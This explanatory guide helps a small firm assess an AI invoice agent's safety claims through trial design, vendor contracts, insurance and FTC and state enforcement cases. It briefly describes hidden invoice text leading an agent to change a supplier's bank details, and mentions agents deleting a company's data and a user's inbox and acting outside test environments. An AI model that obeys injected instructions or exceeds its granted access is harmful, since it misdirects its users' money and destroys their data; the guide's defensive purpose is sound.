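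Checking 300 test invoices at two minutes each would take ten hours, or $400 of the manager's time at $40 an hour. It would be cheaper to start with 50 test invoices and then count the agent's first real drafts toward the 300, since the manager has to check those anyway. At 200 invoices a month, the total would reach 300 in five or six weeks. Until then, the agent should have no more access than it had in the trial.

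These limits apply only to work that resembles the trial. A trial on three hundred clean invoices from regular suppliers is weak evidence of how the agent will handle a foreign supplier's first invoice, and running fifty copies of one invoice is closer to one test than to fifty. The limits also stop applying when the vendor changes the model. They don't apply to attacks, because an attacker looks for cases the agent handles badly. OpenAI similarly warns that an absence of failures in its own tests did not establish that the model would be reliable elsewhere.

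A single blocked edit in the access check is much firmer evidence than many correctly handled invoices. The accounting program applies a fixed rule to the agent's login, so if it blocks that login from editing a supplier today, it should do the same tomorrow, whatever the agent has read in the meantime. The check can still go wrong if the agent has another login or if somebody later widens its permissions, but the manager can look for both.

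A trial can verify limits on an agent's access more firmly than it can verify good behaviour, and the firm should decide what to connect on that basis. If the agent's login can only draft bills, a 6% error rate that the trial missed mostly means correcting bills before payment. If the login can also change bank details and release money, 50 invoices processed without error are not enough to justify connecting it.

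## Contracts, liability limits and insurance

Limiting an agent's access reduces the damage it can do, but some losses will still happen, and the contract largely decides who pays for them. The contract also gives evidence, before anything goes wrong, of how much the vendor trusts its safety claims. A vendor that trusts them can promise a remedy if they turn out to be false, so the 12-person firm can learn from comparing the sales page with the terms it has to accept.

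### The clauses that matter

A warranty is a promise in the contract that a statement about the product is true. The most useful kind for a small buyer is probably a documentation warranty, in which the vendor promises that the product works as its user guide describes. If the guide to the invoice agent states that every payment waits for approval, this warranty makes that statement binding.

Many vendors instead supply the product "as is", meaning the buyer accepts it with whatever faults it has. The *Terms of Service* of Cassidy, an agent vendor, state in capitals that the company "does not provide any warranties to you".

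A liability cap is the most the vendor will pay, however much the customer loses. Vendors usually also exclude indirect losses, such as lost profits, which means they pay nothing for them.

An indemnity is a promise to cover claims that outsiders bring. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, which apply to its business plans, the company will defend a customer accused of infringing someone's intellectual property. That indemnity doesn't cover a customer whose agent emails private details to the wrong person.

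An entire-agreement clause makes the contract replace whatever the two sides said earlier. Anthropic's contract has one, and allows other amendments only in writing signed by both parties. The invoice agent's vendor could use such a clause to argue that its answers to the eight-question email are not part of the contract. The firm might still have a remedy under laws against deception.

Vendors also reserve the right to change their terms and products. Anthropic normally gives business customers 30 days' notice of new terms, while Intuit, the maker of QuickBooks, applies changes to the terms of its Builder product immediately. Product changes can matter more, because if the contract lets the vendor switch models without notice, the firm's trial results can go out of date without any breach.

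### A $40,000 loss under a $1,200 cap

Suppose a hidden instruction makes the agent change a supplier's bank details, the office manager misses it, and the firm pays $40,000 to a fraudster. The contract caps the vendor's liability at the fees paid in the previous 12 months. At $100 a month, the firm could recover at most $1,200, or 3% of its loss. If the fraud happened in the third month, the limit would be $300.

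To receive even that, the firm would have to show that the vendor broke a promise or was negligent, which is hard when the vendor promised very little. The vendor might also argue that the lost money was an indirect loss. A US customer of Anthropic has to take a contract dispute to an arbitrator in San Francisco, and a British customer has to take one to an arbitrator in Dublin. Legal fees could easily exceed $1,200.

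There are good reasons to cap a vendor's liability, but they don't show that a year's fees is the right limit. A vendor that earns $1,200 a year from a customer can't guarantee every payment the customer makes, and an office manager who knew that the vendor would refund any mistake might check payments less carefully.

### Sales pages and terms compared

In May 2026, Anthropic launched a package that connects its model to QuickBooks, PayPal and other programs that small firms use. *Introducing Claude for Small Business* tells owners that "you approve before anything sends, posts, or pays". Under the heading "Built for trust", it adds that an owner can let a task "run end-to-end". Approval is therefore at least partly the customer's choice, and a small business should find out which settings control it.

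The package runs inside a product called Cowork, and Anthropic applies its individual terms to people who use Cowork through a Free, Pro or Max plan. An owner who signs up alone to save money might not notice that these terms apply. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) define "Actions" to include operating other software, and warn that these may not "operate as you intended". The user bears the risk and has to cover Anthropic's losses from claims connected with that use.

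The customer-service agent Fin advertises a "Million Dollar Guarantee" that offers dissatisfied customers "up to $1M of your money back". *Fin Guarantee* (2025), which the vendor published under its former name, Intercom, limits the refund to what the customer spent on Fin, so a firm that spent $600 would get $600.

| Product | Sales page | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, business plan | "Built for trust" | "As is"; cap of the past 12 months' fees |
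| Claude, individual plan | The same page | At the user's own risk; cap of six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater |
| Fin | "Million Dollar Guarantee" | Refund of Fin fees within 90 days, after at least 250 paid conversations |

A separate Fin offer goes beyond a refund. The company promises $1 million if the agent resolves fewer than 65% of conversations, but it designed the offer for high-volume customers.

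Some clauses can make a product unsuitable for its intended job. Cognition's *Platform Terms of Service* (2025) prohibits customers who sign up online from processing bank account numbers with Devin, its coding agent. That may be reasonable for a coding agent, but if the invoice agent's vendor had copied the clause, the 12-person firm would violate it the first time it processed an invoice containing a bank account number. Cognition also accepts responsibility for a security breach only to the extent that its own gross negligence caused it.

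None of this shows that these agents are unsafe. Anthropic disclaims nearly everything in its contracts, even though it publishes far more test results than most vendors.

### Studies of AI contracts

Such terms are common. For *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026), two researchers independently read 14 policy documents covering nine AI coding tools. The documents consistently made users responsible for checking the output and for its consequences. They also treated an agent's actions as an extension of the user's intent, however much the agent did on its own. One of the nine tools was Cursor, whose agent deleted PocketOS's data. Cursor's terms require users to defend the vendor against claims over unauthorised use, broken laws or content they submit.

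*Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) examined the consumer terms of six AI services, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot, as they stood in November 2025. Two people annotated each service's terms using a list of 59 questions. All six companies disclaimed warranties, even to paying users, and could change the service without notice. The study left out business plans, so it is most relevant to owners who use a personal subscription at work.

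Mack's *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law* covers business contracts and uses data from TermScout, a company that rates and certifies contracts.

| Term in the contract | AI vendors | Online software generally |
|---|---|---|
| Caps the vendor's liability | 88% | 81% |
| Caps the customer's liability | 38% | 44% |
| Warrants that the product matches its documentation | 17% | 42% |
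| Commits the vendor to obeying all applicable laws | 17% | 36% |
| Lets the vendor use data beyond what the service needs | 92% | 63% |

The documentation warranty is the most important row for the firm, since few AI vendors promise even that their product will match its own user guide. Mack doesn't give the number of AI contracts. The percentages for AI vendors would all fit a sample of just 24, though they would also fit some larger ones. With 24 contracts, the difference between 88% and 81% could easily be chance, while the gap on documentation would be harder to attribute to chance. The figures also cover AI vendors in general, not agent vendors specifically.

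### When a promise is good evidence

If careful and careless vendors offer the same terms, a buyer can't use the terms to tell them apart. A promise is informative only if careless vendors would avoid making it because it would cost them more than it would cost careful ones. Economists call such a promise a signal.

The invented vendors from the discussion of "lemons" illustrate this. The careful one spends $95 a month on each customer and the careless one spends $60. Buyers would pay $120 if they believed a vendor was careful, but only $65 if they believed it was careless. Suppose the careful vendor's agent misdirects $40,000 for one customer in 1,000 each year, and the careless vendor's agent does so for one in 50.

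| Per customer per month | Careful vendor | Careless vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost of repaying the full $40,000 | $3.33 | $66.67 |
| Profit at $120 with that promise | $21.67 | Loss of $6.67 |
| Expected cost of repaying up to 12 months' fees | $0.12 | $2.40 |
| Profit at $120 with that promise | $24.88 | $57.60 |

The careless vendor would lose money by promising full repayment, so it does better to sell openly at $65 and make a $5 profit. A buyer who sees the full promise can infer that the vendor is careful. With the capped promise, the careless vendor can copy the careful one and make more than twice as much profit, so the buyer can't use the promise to tell them apart.

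The vendor must also be able to pay. A start-up with $200,000 in the bank could cover five losses of $40,000. If one malicious email caused losses of that size at ten of its customers, five of them would get nothing. A vendor close to bankruptcy has little to lose by promising more than it can pay.

Fin's refund is a signal of whether customers will be satisfied after 90 days, since a poor product would lead to more refunds. Its maker also charges by result, and in Stripe's *Intercom on the evolution of value-based pricing for AI agents like Fin*, one of the maker's staff says that "we now carry a lot of the risk", meaning that the company loses revenue when the agent performs badly. But neither arrangement reveals much about how well the agent resists attack, and neither does a year without incidents.

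A signal of safety would have to cost the vendor money when the agent causes harm. A good one would be a promise, backed by insurance, to repay up to $25,000 in payments that the agent sent without approval. The firm may not find a vendor that offers this for $100 a month.

### How ordinary insurance treats AI losses

If the vendor won't pay for a loss, the firm's own insurer might. Until recently, most business policies didn't mention AI, so they could cover an AI-related loss because nothing in them excluded it. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) describes how insurers are now ending this "silent AI" cover, much as they ended similar cover for hacking losses about 20 years ago.

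In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The office drafts standard forms for US insurers and is unrelated to ISO 42001. The broadest exclusion Lyons describes, form CG 40 47, removes general liability cover for injury or damage "arising out of" generative AI. *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, from Big “I”, a trade association for insurance agents, gives the definition, which covers any trained system that can create content or responses, such as text or code. That would include an invoice agent built on a language model.

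Even without this exclusion, general liability insurance wouldn't normally replace the $40,000 that the firm sent to a fraudster. It pays when a business injures other people, damages their property or commits certain other wrongs, such as libel. The exclusion would matter if, for example, the firm's agent emailed customers a false accusation about a competitor.

Nobody yet knows how many small firms have the exclusion. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reported in July that more insurers were filing AI exclusion forms, but that their use would become clear only as policies came up for renewal. By November, exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies, according to *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026). *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've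 Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026) reports a similar warning from Erin Kenneally, whose company wants to sell insurers the evidence they need to price AI risk.

Cyber insurers, by contrast, were mostly clarifying how existing wording applies to AI rather than adding exclusions, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026). QBE, for instance, said its cyber policy still covers the loss if an AI-related event leads to a conventional cyber incident. But some insurers were discussing exclusions for cases where one model's failure affects many companies at once.

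Most cyber policies assume a security event, such as a break-in, but an agent can cause a loss using access that the firm deliberately gave it. Claims Journal reports that some insurers may treat an agent's costly decision as a non-cyber event if the agent was working as designed. *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (Salangsang, 2026) gives the example of the PocketOS deletion, in which there was no intruder and the key was genuine. An insurer could dispute such a claim even if the policy never mentions AI.

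When an agent sends a payment because of a hidden instruction, there is an attacker but perhaps no break-in. Crime insurance, or an addition to a cyber policy, may cover money lost to fraud. Some of this coverage applies only if the fraudster deceived an employee, and it may be unclear whether deceiving the agent counts.

The firm should put two cases to its insurer or broker in writing. In one, text hidden in an invoice causes the agent to change a supplier's bank details. In the other, the agent pays the wrong supplier by mistake, with no attack involved. The firm should ask which policy would pay in each case, up to what amount, and whether the answer will change at renewal.

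### Insurance for agent failures

Several companies now sell cover written for AI, but the name of the product doesn't always reveal whose losses it covers.

| Cover | Who is insured | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| HSB's AI liability insurance | Small and midsize businesses that use AI | Lawsuits over that use |
| Counterpart's AI cover | Small businesses with its professional liability policies | AI-related risks in their professional work |
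| Klaimee | Companies that deploy AI agents | Liability for what the agents do |
| AIUC's insurance | Companies that sell certified agents | Losses the agents cause |

IA Magazine's *HSB Announces AI Liability Insurance for Small to Midsized Businesses* describes cover against lawsuits, which could help if a customer sued the 12-person firm over the agent's mistake. It's unclear whether this cover would also replace the firm's own $40,000. Counterpart's cover, described in FinTech Global's *Counterpart expands AI coverage for small businesses* (2025), has the advantage of being part of a policy that a small professional firm may need anyway. The entry for Klaimee, a start-up, comes from the company's own description on the site of its investor, Y Combinator.

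A vendor's liability insurance pays what the vendor legally owes, and the contract limits what it owes. If a firm pays $100 a month and the contract caps the vendor's liability at 12 months' fees, the firm's claim is worth at most $1,200, even if the vendor has a $5 million policy. The policy only makes it more likely that the vendor can pay that amount.

Insurers also have little data for setting prices. In *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, a magazine article for actuaries, Li describes an agent that deleted the inbox of Summer Yue, a director at Meta's AI laboratory. It was difficult to reconstruct what the agent had done and why. A firm that keeps its own logs will find it easier to prove a claim.

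### Terms a small buyer can get

Lawyers have published good model clauses for AI buyers, but mainly for large ones. The pro-buyer terms in Business Law Today (2024) are meant for businesses that spend substantial sums. *Contracting around AI*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says customers can sometimes get a higher liability cap by choosing a more expensive enterprise plan. Since the firm pays only $100 a month, it should concentrate on promises that a careful vendor can keep with almost no effort or expense. The most useful step is to attach to the contract the vendor's answers to the eight questions and have both sides sign, so that the entire-agreement clause no longer excludes them. The firm can also ask for 30 days' notice of new terms and the right to leave with a refund of unused fees.

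National Law Review notes that vendors who refuse to indemnify customers for wrong outputs may still accept duties to detect errors or keep a person involved. If the vendor refuses those too, the firm can at least pay monthly and limit the agent's permissions so that the firm could bear the worst likely loss.

Buying as a group could improve the terms. A trade association with 200 members each paying $1,200 a year would bring the vendor $240,000 a year, enough to justify some negotiation. Some software marketplaces also have a standard contract that sellers can adopt, which saves each buyer from reading a new one. The firm should still check who is liable, because a marketplace may accept no responsibility for the products it lists.

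Group offers often bring a discount rather than better terms. The *Fin (formerly Intercom)* page from Enterprise Ireland, the Irish state agency for business development, lists a free first year for eligible start-ups with up to 25 employees. Intercom excludes customers on promotional plans from the Fin guarantee, so a start-up that takes the discount would probably lose the refund. An association negotiating for its members should ask for a higher liability cap before a lower price, and make sure the cap applies to each member separately. A single $240,000 cap for the whole group would cover only six losses of $40,000.

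## Legal action against false security claims

An entire-agreement clause can keep a vendor's sales page out of the contract, but if the page was false, regulators can still act against the vendor and, in some places, buyers can sue. Court filings and regulators' orders are mostly public, so a small business can find out in a few minutes whether anyone has publicly accused its vendor of misleading customers. The results need careful interpretation, because regulators act against few companies, often years after the claim appeared.

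### How US law defines deception

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. In a letter to Congress, the FTC (1983) said that a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers who act reasonably and is material, which means it is likely to affect their decisions about the product. The agency doesn't have to show that the claim misled anyone.

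The FTC judges an advertisement aimed at doctors in light of what doctors know, so it should judge a page aimed at small firms by how an office manager would understand it. If reasonable readers could understand a sentence in two ways and one of them is false, the seller is liable for the false one. A vendor would therefore take a legal risk by saying its agent "cannot" change bank details when it has only instructed the model not to.

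Sellers can seldom argue that a safety claim was immaterial, because the FTC presumes that express claims and claims about safety matter to buyers. The agency also warns that accurate details further down may not correct a false headline and that routine disclaimers may not cure a deceptive message. A vendor that supplies its agent "as is" can therefore still break the law by making deceptive claims on its sales page.

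The FTC generally ignores puffery, meaning obvious exaggeration that ordinary customers don't take seriously. "Bank-grade AI you can trust" might qualify. But the agency looks at the whole advertisement. It once rejected a seller's defence that calling a television antenna an "electronic miracle" was puffery. The seller's other inflated claims gave buyers more reason to believe this one.

The FTC is also more reluctant to act on cheap, frequently purchased products that customers can easily judge for themselves, since their sellers depend on repeat business. By that reasoning, claims that an agent resists attacks deserve more attention than most, since customers can't check them through ordinary use.

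### Evidence a seller needs before making a claim

A seller also needs evidence for what it advertises, a duty known as substantiation. Under the FTC's (1984) policy, a company must have a "reasonable basis" for an objective claim before publishing it. A company that guesses correctly has still broken the law, although the FTC often won't pursue it if later evidence proves the claim true.

How much evidence a seller needs depends on the product, the type of claim and what experts in the field consider reasonable. The FTC also weighs the harm a false claim could do against the benefits of a true one and the cost of testing. If a seller refers to evidence, for example by saying "tests prove", it must have at least that evidence.

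The claim on the invented sales page that the invoice agent "blocks 99% of prompt injection attacks" implies that somebody tested it. Suppose the vendor tried 100 attacks and one worked. Even if those attacks were a fair sample, the agent's true blocking rate could be as low as about 95%. If they came from an old public list, the result would also be a poor guide to how the agent handles attackers who adapt, as Nasr and colleagues showed. A false claim could cost one customer $40,000, while the vendor can spread the cost of a better test over all its customers, so the FTC's factors favour a demanding standard of evidence.

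The FTC's *Notice of Penalty Offenses Concerning Substantiation of Product Claims* holds claims about a product's "safety features" to a higher standard, requiring competent and reliable scientific evidence. It's unclear whether the agency would count a filter for hidden instructions as a safety feature.

This policy gives buyers no right to see a vendor's evidence, but they can ask for it. The office manager could quote the sentence about 99% in an email and ask what evidence the vendor had when it published the figure. A vendor that followed the rules should be able to answer within a day or two.

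### Business customers

When a business buys something, the FTC can protect it as a consumer. DLA Piper's *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (2026) counts 13 FTC cases since 2024 over "AI-washing", or false and exaggerated claims about AI. Seven of the last eight concerned claims made to other businesses, so the 12-person firm is the kind of customer the agency has recently been protecting.

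However, only the FTC can enforce Section 5, so a business deceived by a vendor can report the vendor to the agency but cannot sue under that law. The FTC may also struggle to get customers their money back. If a company has violated only the FTC Act and refuses to settle, the agency must first win an order in its own administrative process and then bring a second case in federal court. DLA Piper points out that this gives the agency a limited path to payment without a settlement.

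### Cases about security claims

ControlScan sold security and privacy seals for online shops to display, starting in about October 2005 according to the FTC (2010). The FTC alleged that the company gave out seals with "little or no verification" of the shops' protections.

The seals also showed the current date, which implied a recent check, but ControlScan reviewed some sites only weekly and others not at all after the first approval. The FTC settlement required ControlScan to stop making such claims and tell shops to take the seals down. The agency suspended a $750,000 judgment because the company couldn't pay, and its founder gave up $102,000. A similar case against TRUSTe followed four years later. The Los Angeles Times' *Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers* (2014) reported that TRUSTe also settled without admitting wrongdoing.

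Zoom advertised "end-to-end, 256-bit encryption", which means only the people in a meeting can read its contents. According to the FTC, Zoom kept keys that could have given it access to customers' meetings, and used weaker encryption than it had promised. It also left some recordings unencrypted on its servers for up to 60 days. The 2020 settlement banned further misrepresentations and required a security programme, with an outside assessment every two years.

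The FTC's settlement gave Zoom's customers no money, although Zoom agreed in 2021 to pay $85 million to settle a separate class action by users. Rohit Chopra, one of two commissioners who voted against the FTC settlement, objected that it did nothing for small businesses that had relied on Zoom's claims. The FTC's action also came too late to help most of these businesses choose a product. The FTC said Zoom had made the false claims since at least 2016, and Zoom had already grown from 10 million to 300 million users between December 2019 and April 2020.

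GoDaddy's customers look more like the 12-person firm. The company hosts websites, and small businesses are the typical customers of its shared hosting service. It advertised "award-winning security" and a team that monitored sites "around the clock". In FTC's *GoDaddy Complaint*, the agency alleged the following about that service:

- In September 2020, GoDaddy could see only about 15,000 of the roughly 450,000 devices it later identified, or one in thirty.
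- In autumn 2019, about 30,000 of its servers ran software that no longer received security updates.
- It kept some security logs for seven days or not at all, although its own policy required a year.
- Intruders repeatedly reached customers' websites and data between 2019 and December 2022.

In its case against GoDaddy, the FTC quoted the company's claims of "award-winning security" and round-the-clock monitoring. The first might pass for puffery on its own, but the second is a factual claim. The agency announced the case in January 2025 and made the order final in May. The FTC says GoDaddy must run a proper security programme, hire an outside assessor and stop misrepresenting its security. The order also covers claims to comply with a standard-setting organisation's programme, so a false compliance badge could violate it.

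Illusory Systems ran a service for moving digital assets and called itself a "security-first" company. According to the allegations, as summarised in National Law Review, it released faulty code in June 2022 and hackers began exploiting it just over a month later. Tilley reports in *FTC settlement requires tech company to return millions stolen by hackers* that they took about $186 million. In a settlement announced in December 2025, Illusory agreed to return any recovered money it still held. The settlement does nothing for customers whose money the company never recovered, who lost roughly $100 million.

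National Law Review's *When “We Take Security Seriously” Isn’t Enough* (2026) describes another case of this kind, which the FTC completed on 5 June 2026. Illuminate Education had promised to protect students' information. According to Inside Privacy's *FTC announces 10 year information security consent orders with Illuminate Education*, the FTC alleged that Illuminate stored the information unencrypted until January 2022, although another vendor had warned the company of many weaknesses as early as 2020. Illuminate must now run a security programme with regular reviews of who has access.

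All these cases concern company security. The FTC could compare the companies' statements with records such as encryption settings and server lists. A claim about an agent's behaviour is harder to disprove, because somebody has to run the agent and measure what it does.

### Cases about AI performance

Several cases about AI products depend on that kind of measurement. The FTC brought all of them except the case against Pieces Technologies, which the Texas attorney general brought.

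| Company | Claim | What the agency alleged | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolv, 2024 | Its AI scanners would find weapons and ignore harmless objects | They missed some weapons and flagged harmless objects | Some schools could cancel their contracts |
| IntelliVision, 2024 | Its facial recognition had no gender or racial bias | It lacked evidence for the claim | No such claims without proper tests |
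| Pieces Technologies, 2024 | Its medical summaries had a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 in 100,000 | The figure was probably inaccurate | It must explain how it calculates such figures |
| Workado, 2025 | Its detector of AI-written text was 98% accurate | It was about 53% accurate on general text | Future claims need evidence |
| Growth Cave, 2026 | Its software automated nearly 100% of running an online course | Users had to do much of the work by hand | A ban on misleading AI claims |
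| Air AI, 2026 | Buyers would earn substantial income, with refunds guaranteed | The income and refund claims were false | $18 million judgment, largely suspended; $50,000 to pay |
| Cox Media Group and two other firms, 2026 | AI used overheard conversations to target advertisements | The firms resold email lists | $930,000 |

DiResta (2026) explains in *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* that Workado advertised a tool for ordinary writing, but its developers had trained the underlying model mainly to classify academic text. The tool's 53% accuracy is close to useless, because a coin toss would be right half the time on an even mix of human and AI writing. An agent vendor could easily make a similar mistake by quoting the model developer's test results as if they applied to its finished agent.

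Pieces sold its product to hospitals, which used it to summarise patients' records. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 100,000 summaries contain a severe error, a company would need to check about 300,000 independent summaries and find none. At two minutes each, that would take 10,000 hours. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty. The settlement is still useful to buyers because it lets the company advertise an error rate only if it discloses what the rate means and how it was calculated. A vendor that advertises an attack success rate could voluntarily disclose the same information.

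Small businesses were among Air AI's customers. The $50,000 it has to pay is about 0.28% of the judgment. Former customers may therefore learn very little about their chance of a refund from a large judgment in a headline.

The Cox case had a better outcome for buyers. Small businesses had paid for a service called "Active Listening", which the FTC alleged didn't listen to anyone. The FTC (2026) made the orders final on 27 August. Cox must pay $880,000 and the two smaller firms $25,000 each, and the agency says it will use the money to compensate customers.

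The FTC also accused the two smaller firms of supplying Cox with the misleading marketing material. An AI agent vendor may copy safety claims from the company that develops its model. If that company gave vendors false claims to use in their advertising, the FTC could try the same argument against it.

### The FTC's approach since 2025

In January 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to review actions taken under the previous administration's AI policy. That July, in its AI Action Plan, the government told the FTC to reconsider investigations and orders that "unduly burden AI innovation". In December, the agency set aside its 2024 order against Rytr, which sold an AI writing tool. The FTC had objected that customers could use the tool to write fake reviews, but it now found that the possibility of misuse did not make the tool unlawful.

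The FTC has continued to pursue false advertising. DLA Piper's *FTC resolves another case involving "AI-washing"* (2026) quotes the agency's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, saying that AI companies' claims are "not infrequently" found to be "wildly inaccurate". The change matters less to buyers of agents than it might seem, because selling a fallible agent was never illegal in itself, and vendors are still breaking the law if they lie about how often their agents fail.

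The FTC made a similar distinction in a policy statement it proposed on 1 July 2026. According to DiResta, the agency would not treat a wrong output alone as a violation, but it could act against a company that misrepresented how likely wrong outputs were. A company could disclose that its system pursues goals users don't expect, but it could not bury the disclosure in its terms of service.

The FTC's proposal is mainly about companies that steer their systems' answers away from accuracy. Noble and Tsukayama (2026), in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, argue that the government should not judge what is true and that the FTC should concentrate on protecting consumers. Their objection doesn't apply to ordinary advertising cases, because the FTC can test whether a detector is 98% accurate without deciding which political opinions an AI system should express.

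The FTC has also turned its attention to agents themselves. Zweifel-Keegan's *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* describes a September 2026 event at which Ferguson rejected the idea that a company could blame its agent for the agent's actions. By the end of that month, the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The inquiry reportedly concerns how the companies control their agents and handle consumer data, including incidents in which agents acted outside their test environments.

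In October, the FTC demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Curi (2026), *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, and CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The demand is not a finding that either company broke the law.

On 14 October, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, alleging that it presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. According to Tech Policy Press, they also allege that ChatGPT encourages delusions and gives dangerous medical advice. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for young users. If the states win, courts will have treated a general assurance of safety as a factual claim, which would make similar wording riskier for agent vendors.

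None of these cases concerns a vendor's claim that its agent resists prompt injection, and no regulator appears to have brought such a case yet. The closest is the IntelliVision case, in which the FTC also alleged that the company had too little evidence for its claim that nobody could trick its facial recognition with a photo or video. This suggests that the FTC would ask an agent vendor for test results to support a claim that its product resists attacks. But facial recognition is not an agent, and the settlement didn't establish how many attacks, or which kinds, a vendor would need to test against to have enough evidence.

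### What a clean legal record is worth

The Atlantic Council's *"Reasonable" cybersecurity in forty-seven cases* (2024) counted 47 FTC cases over unfair or deceptive cybersecurity practices. Even if the FTC had brought them all within ten years, that would be fewer than five a year across the US economy, so most agent vendors with false claims on their websites will never hear from the agency.

Legal action can also come late. The FTC's case against GoDaddy came more than five years after intruders first got in, and the case against Illusory more than three years after the theft. An agent vendor that started in 2025 could mislead customers for years before a case became public. Most FTC investigations into advertising evidence also stay confidential until they are complete, so customers may not know that a vendor is under investigation.

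Suppose the 12-person firm thinks there is a 20% chance that its vendor's safety claims are false. If regulators publicly act against one in a hundred vendors with false claims, and never against honest ones, searching and finding no case should lower the firm's estimate only to about 19.8%. The search is still worth a few minutes because finding a case would be important news.

A case against a vendor is stronger evidence, although it usually ends in a settlement. The FTC needs only "reason to believe" that a company broke the law to file an administrative complaint, and a company that settles normally admits nothing. A buyer should compare the specific allegations with the product it wants to buy. A company under an FTC order may even be a safer choice than it was before. GoDaddy, for example, now has to let an outside assessor review its security.

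Legal action can also improve the claims of companies that regulators never pursue, because their lawyers read these cases and may ask for evidence before approving an advertisement. A company may pay no fine for a first deceptive claim, as in the FTC's case against Zoom, but at the time of that settlement the FTC could seek up to $43,280 for each violation of a final order.

Nobody has measured how much the threat of legal action deters false security claims. The threat can also backfire if a lawyer who sees an untested figure of 99% tells the vendor to delete the figure rather than test it.

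### Suing under state law

Most US states have laws against deceptive practices, and some let a small business sue. These laws differ a great deal, so the business should find out which state's law applies before relying on one.

Texas law is relatively favorable to business customers. Its Deceptive Trade Practices Act covers those with assets below $25 million, and a customer who wins can recover legal fees. If the vendor knew its claim was false, the court can award up to three times the economic loss. The customer must show that it relied on the claim, and usually has to give the vendor 60 days' notice before suing. Massachusetts also lets one business sue another for deceptive conduct, with double or triple damages if the conduct was knowing or wilful.

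New York's FAIR Business Practices Act took effect in February 2026. The state's attorney general can now act against unfair and abusive practices as well as deceptive ones, even when the victims are businesses. But the act did not give businesses a new right to sue. A business that sues must still show that the vendor's conduct was deceptive and aimed at consumers generally. That should be easier when a vendor sells the same $100 agent to everybody through a public website than when two companies negotiate a special contract.

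A lawsuit may be worth bringing only if the firm can recover its legal fees. Suppose the firm has a 40% chance of winning back the $40,000 it paid to a fraudulent vendor, and its lawyer charges $20,000. If the firm always pays its own lawyer, it loses $4,000 on average by suing. If the vendor has to pay the lawyer whenever the firm wins, the firm gains $4,000 on average. A local small-claims court may be cheaper, but its limit on claims could be well below $40,000, and an arbitration clause may affect where the firm can bring the claim.

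Reporting the vendor to the state attorney general costs nothing. The office probably won't pursue a single complaint about a $100 product, but similar complaints from several customers could persuade it to look into them.

### Misleading marketing to businesses in the UK and EU

In Britain, the Business Protection from Misleading Marketing Regulations 2008 prohibit advertising that deceives businesses and is likely to affect their decisions. Local trading standards officers and the Competition and Markets Authority can enforce them, and a serious breach can be a crime. The regulations don't let a deceived customer sue for compensation. Britain strengthened its consumer protection law in 2025, but the changes protect individual consumers, not firms buying software for work.

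A British firm can instead use the Misrepresentation Act 1967 if a false statement of fact persuaded it to sign a contract. If the firm shows that the statement was false and caused a loss, the vendor generally has to pay unless it proves it had reasonable grounds to believe the statement. This is close to the American rule on substantiation, except that the customer can enforce it. Terms that exclude liability for misrepresentation must be reasonable, so an entire-agreement clause may not block the claim.

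The firm can complain for free to the Advertising Standards Authority, whose rules require advertisers to hold evidence for factual claims before publishing them. The authority can publish its ruling and tell the vendor to withdraw the claim, but it can't award damages.

The EU has a directive on misleading advertising to businesses, which each member country puts into its own law. Under the directive, courts or authorities must be able to demand evidence for a factual claim, and to treat the claim as inaccurate if the advertiser doesn't supply enough. Whether a customer can get compensation depends on the country. Some countries also extend parts of their consumer law to businesses, as Italy does for firms with fewer than ten staff.

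### Keeping the evidence

Under any of these laws, the firm first has to show what the vendor claimed, and the vendor may have rewritten its sales page by then. The office manager can save the following in half an hour:

- dated copies of the sales page, trust page and user guide
- the vendor's answers to the eight questions, with the full email thread
- a short note, written before buying, of which claims influenced the decision
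- the contract as it stood on the day the firm accepted it
- results from the firm's own trial, including the agent's settings and permissions

The note about the decision is easy to forget, but it helps show that the firm relied on the vendor's claim, which is hard to prove from memory two years later. If something goes wrong, the firm should also export the agent's logs before they expire and save the email or invoice that set off the incident.

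These records are useful even if the firm never sues. If the firm sends the vendor a copy of the vendor's sales claim and a log that contradicts it, the vendor may offer a refund to avoid a dispute. An insurer will probably want many of the same records, and so will a regulator if other customers complain about the same claim.

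## What checkable safety disclosures could look like

The firm has to save so much evidence because a vendor's safety claims are often vague statements on a web page that can change overnight. A checkable disclosure is a published safety statement that someone other than the vendor can confirm or refute. It would already contain much of what the firm needs in a dispute.

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), a report led by the policy researcher Miles Brundage, examined how far AI developers make claims that others can check. It described developers as trustworthy if they routinely supply enough evidence for their claims. It also warned that verifiable claims are only one part of trustworthy development, because laws and their enforcement matter a great deal too.

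For an agent, a disclosure needs five properties to be checkable.

| Property | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Product and version | "Our AI can't change bank details" | "Invoice Agent 3.2 can't change bank details" |
| A measurable fact | "Strong protection against hidden instructions" | "12 of 400 attacks worked" |
| Who can check it, and how | "Independently tested" | "The testing firm, named here, will confirm this result to anyone who asks" |
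| A date, and an event that voids it | "Tested regularly" | "Tested in September 2026; void if we change the model" |
| A consequence if it is false | "We stand behind our product" | "If this is false, we repay your loss up to $25,000" |

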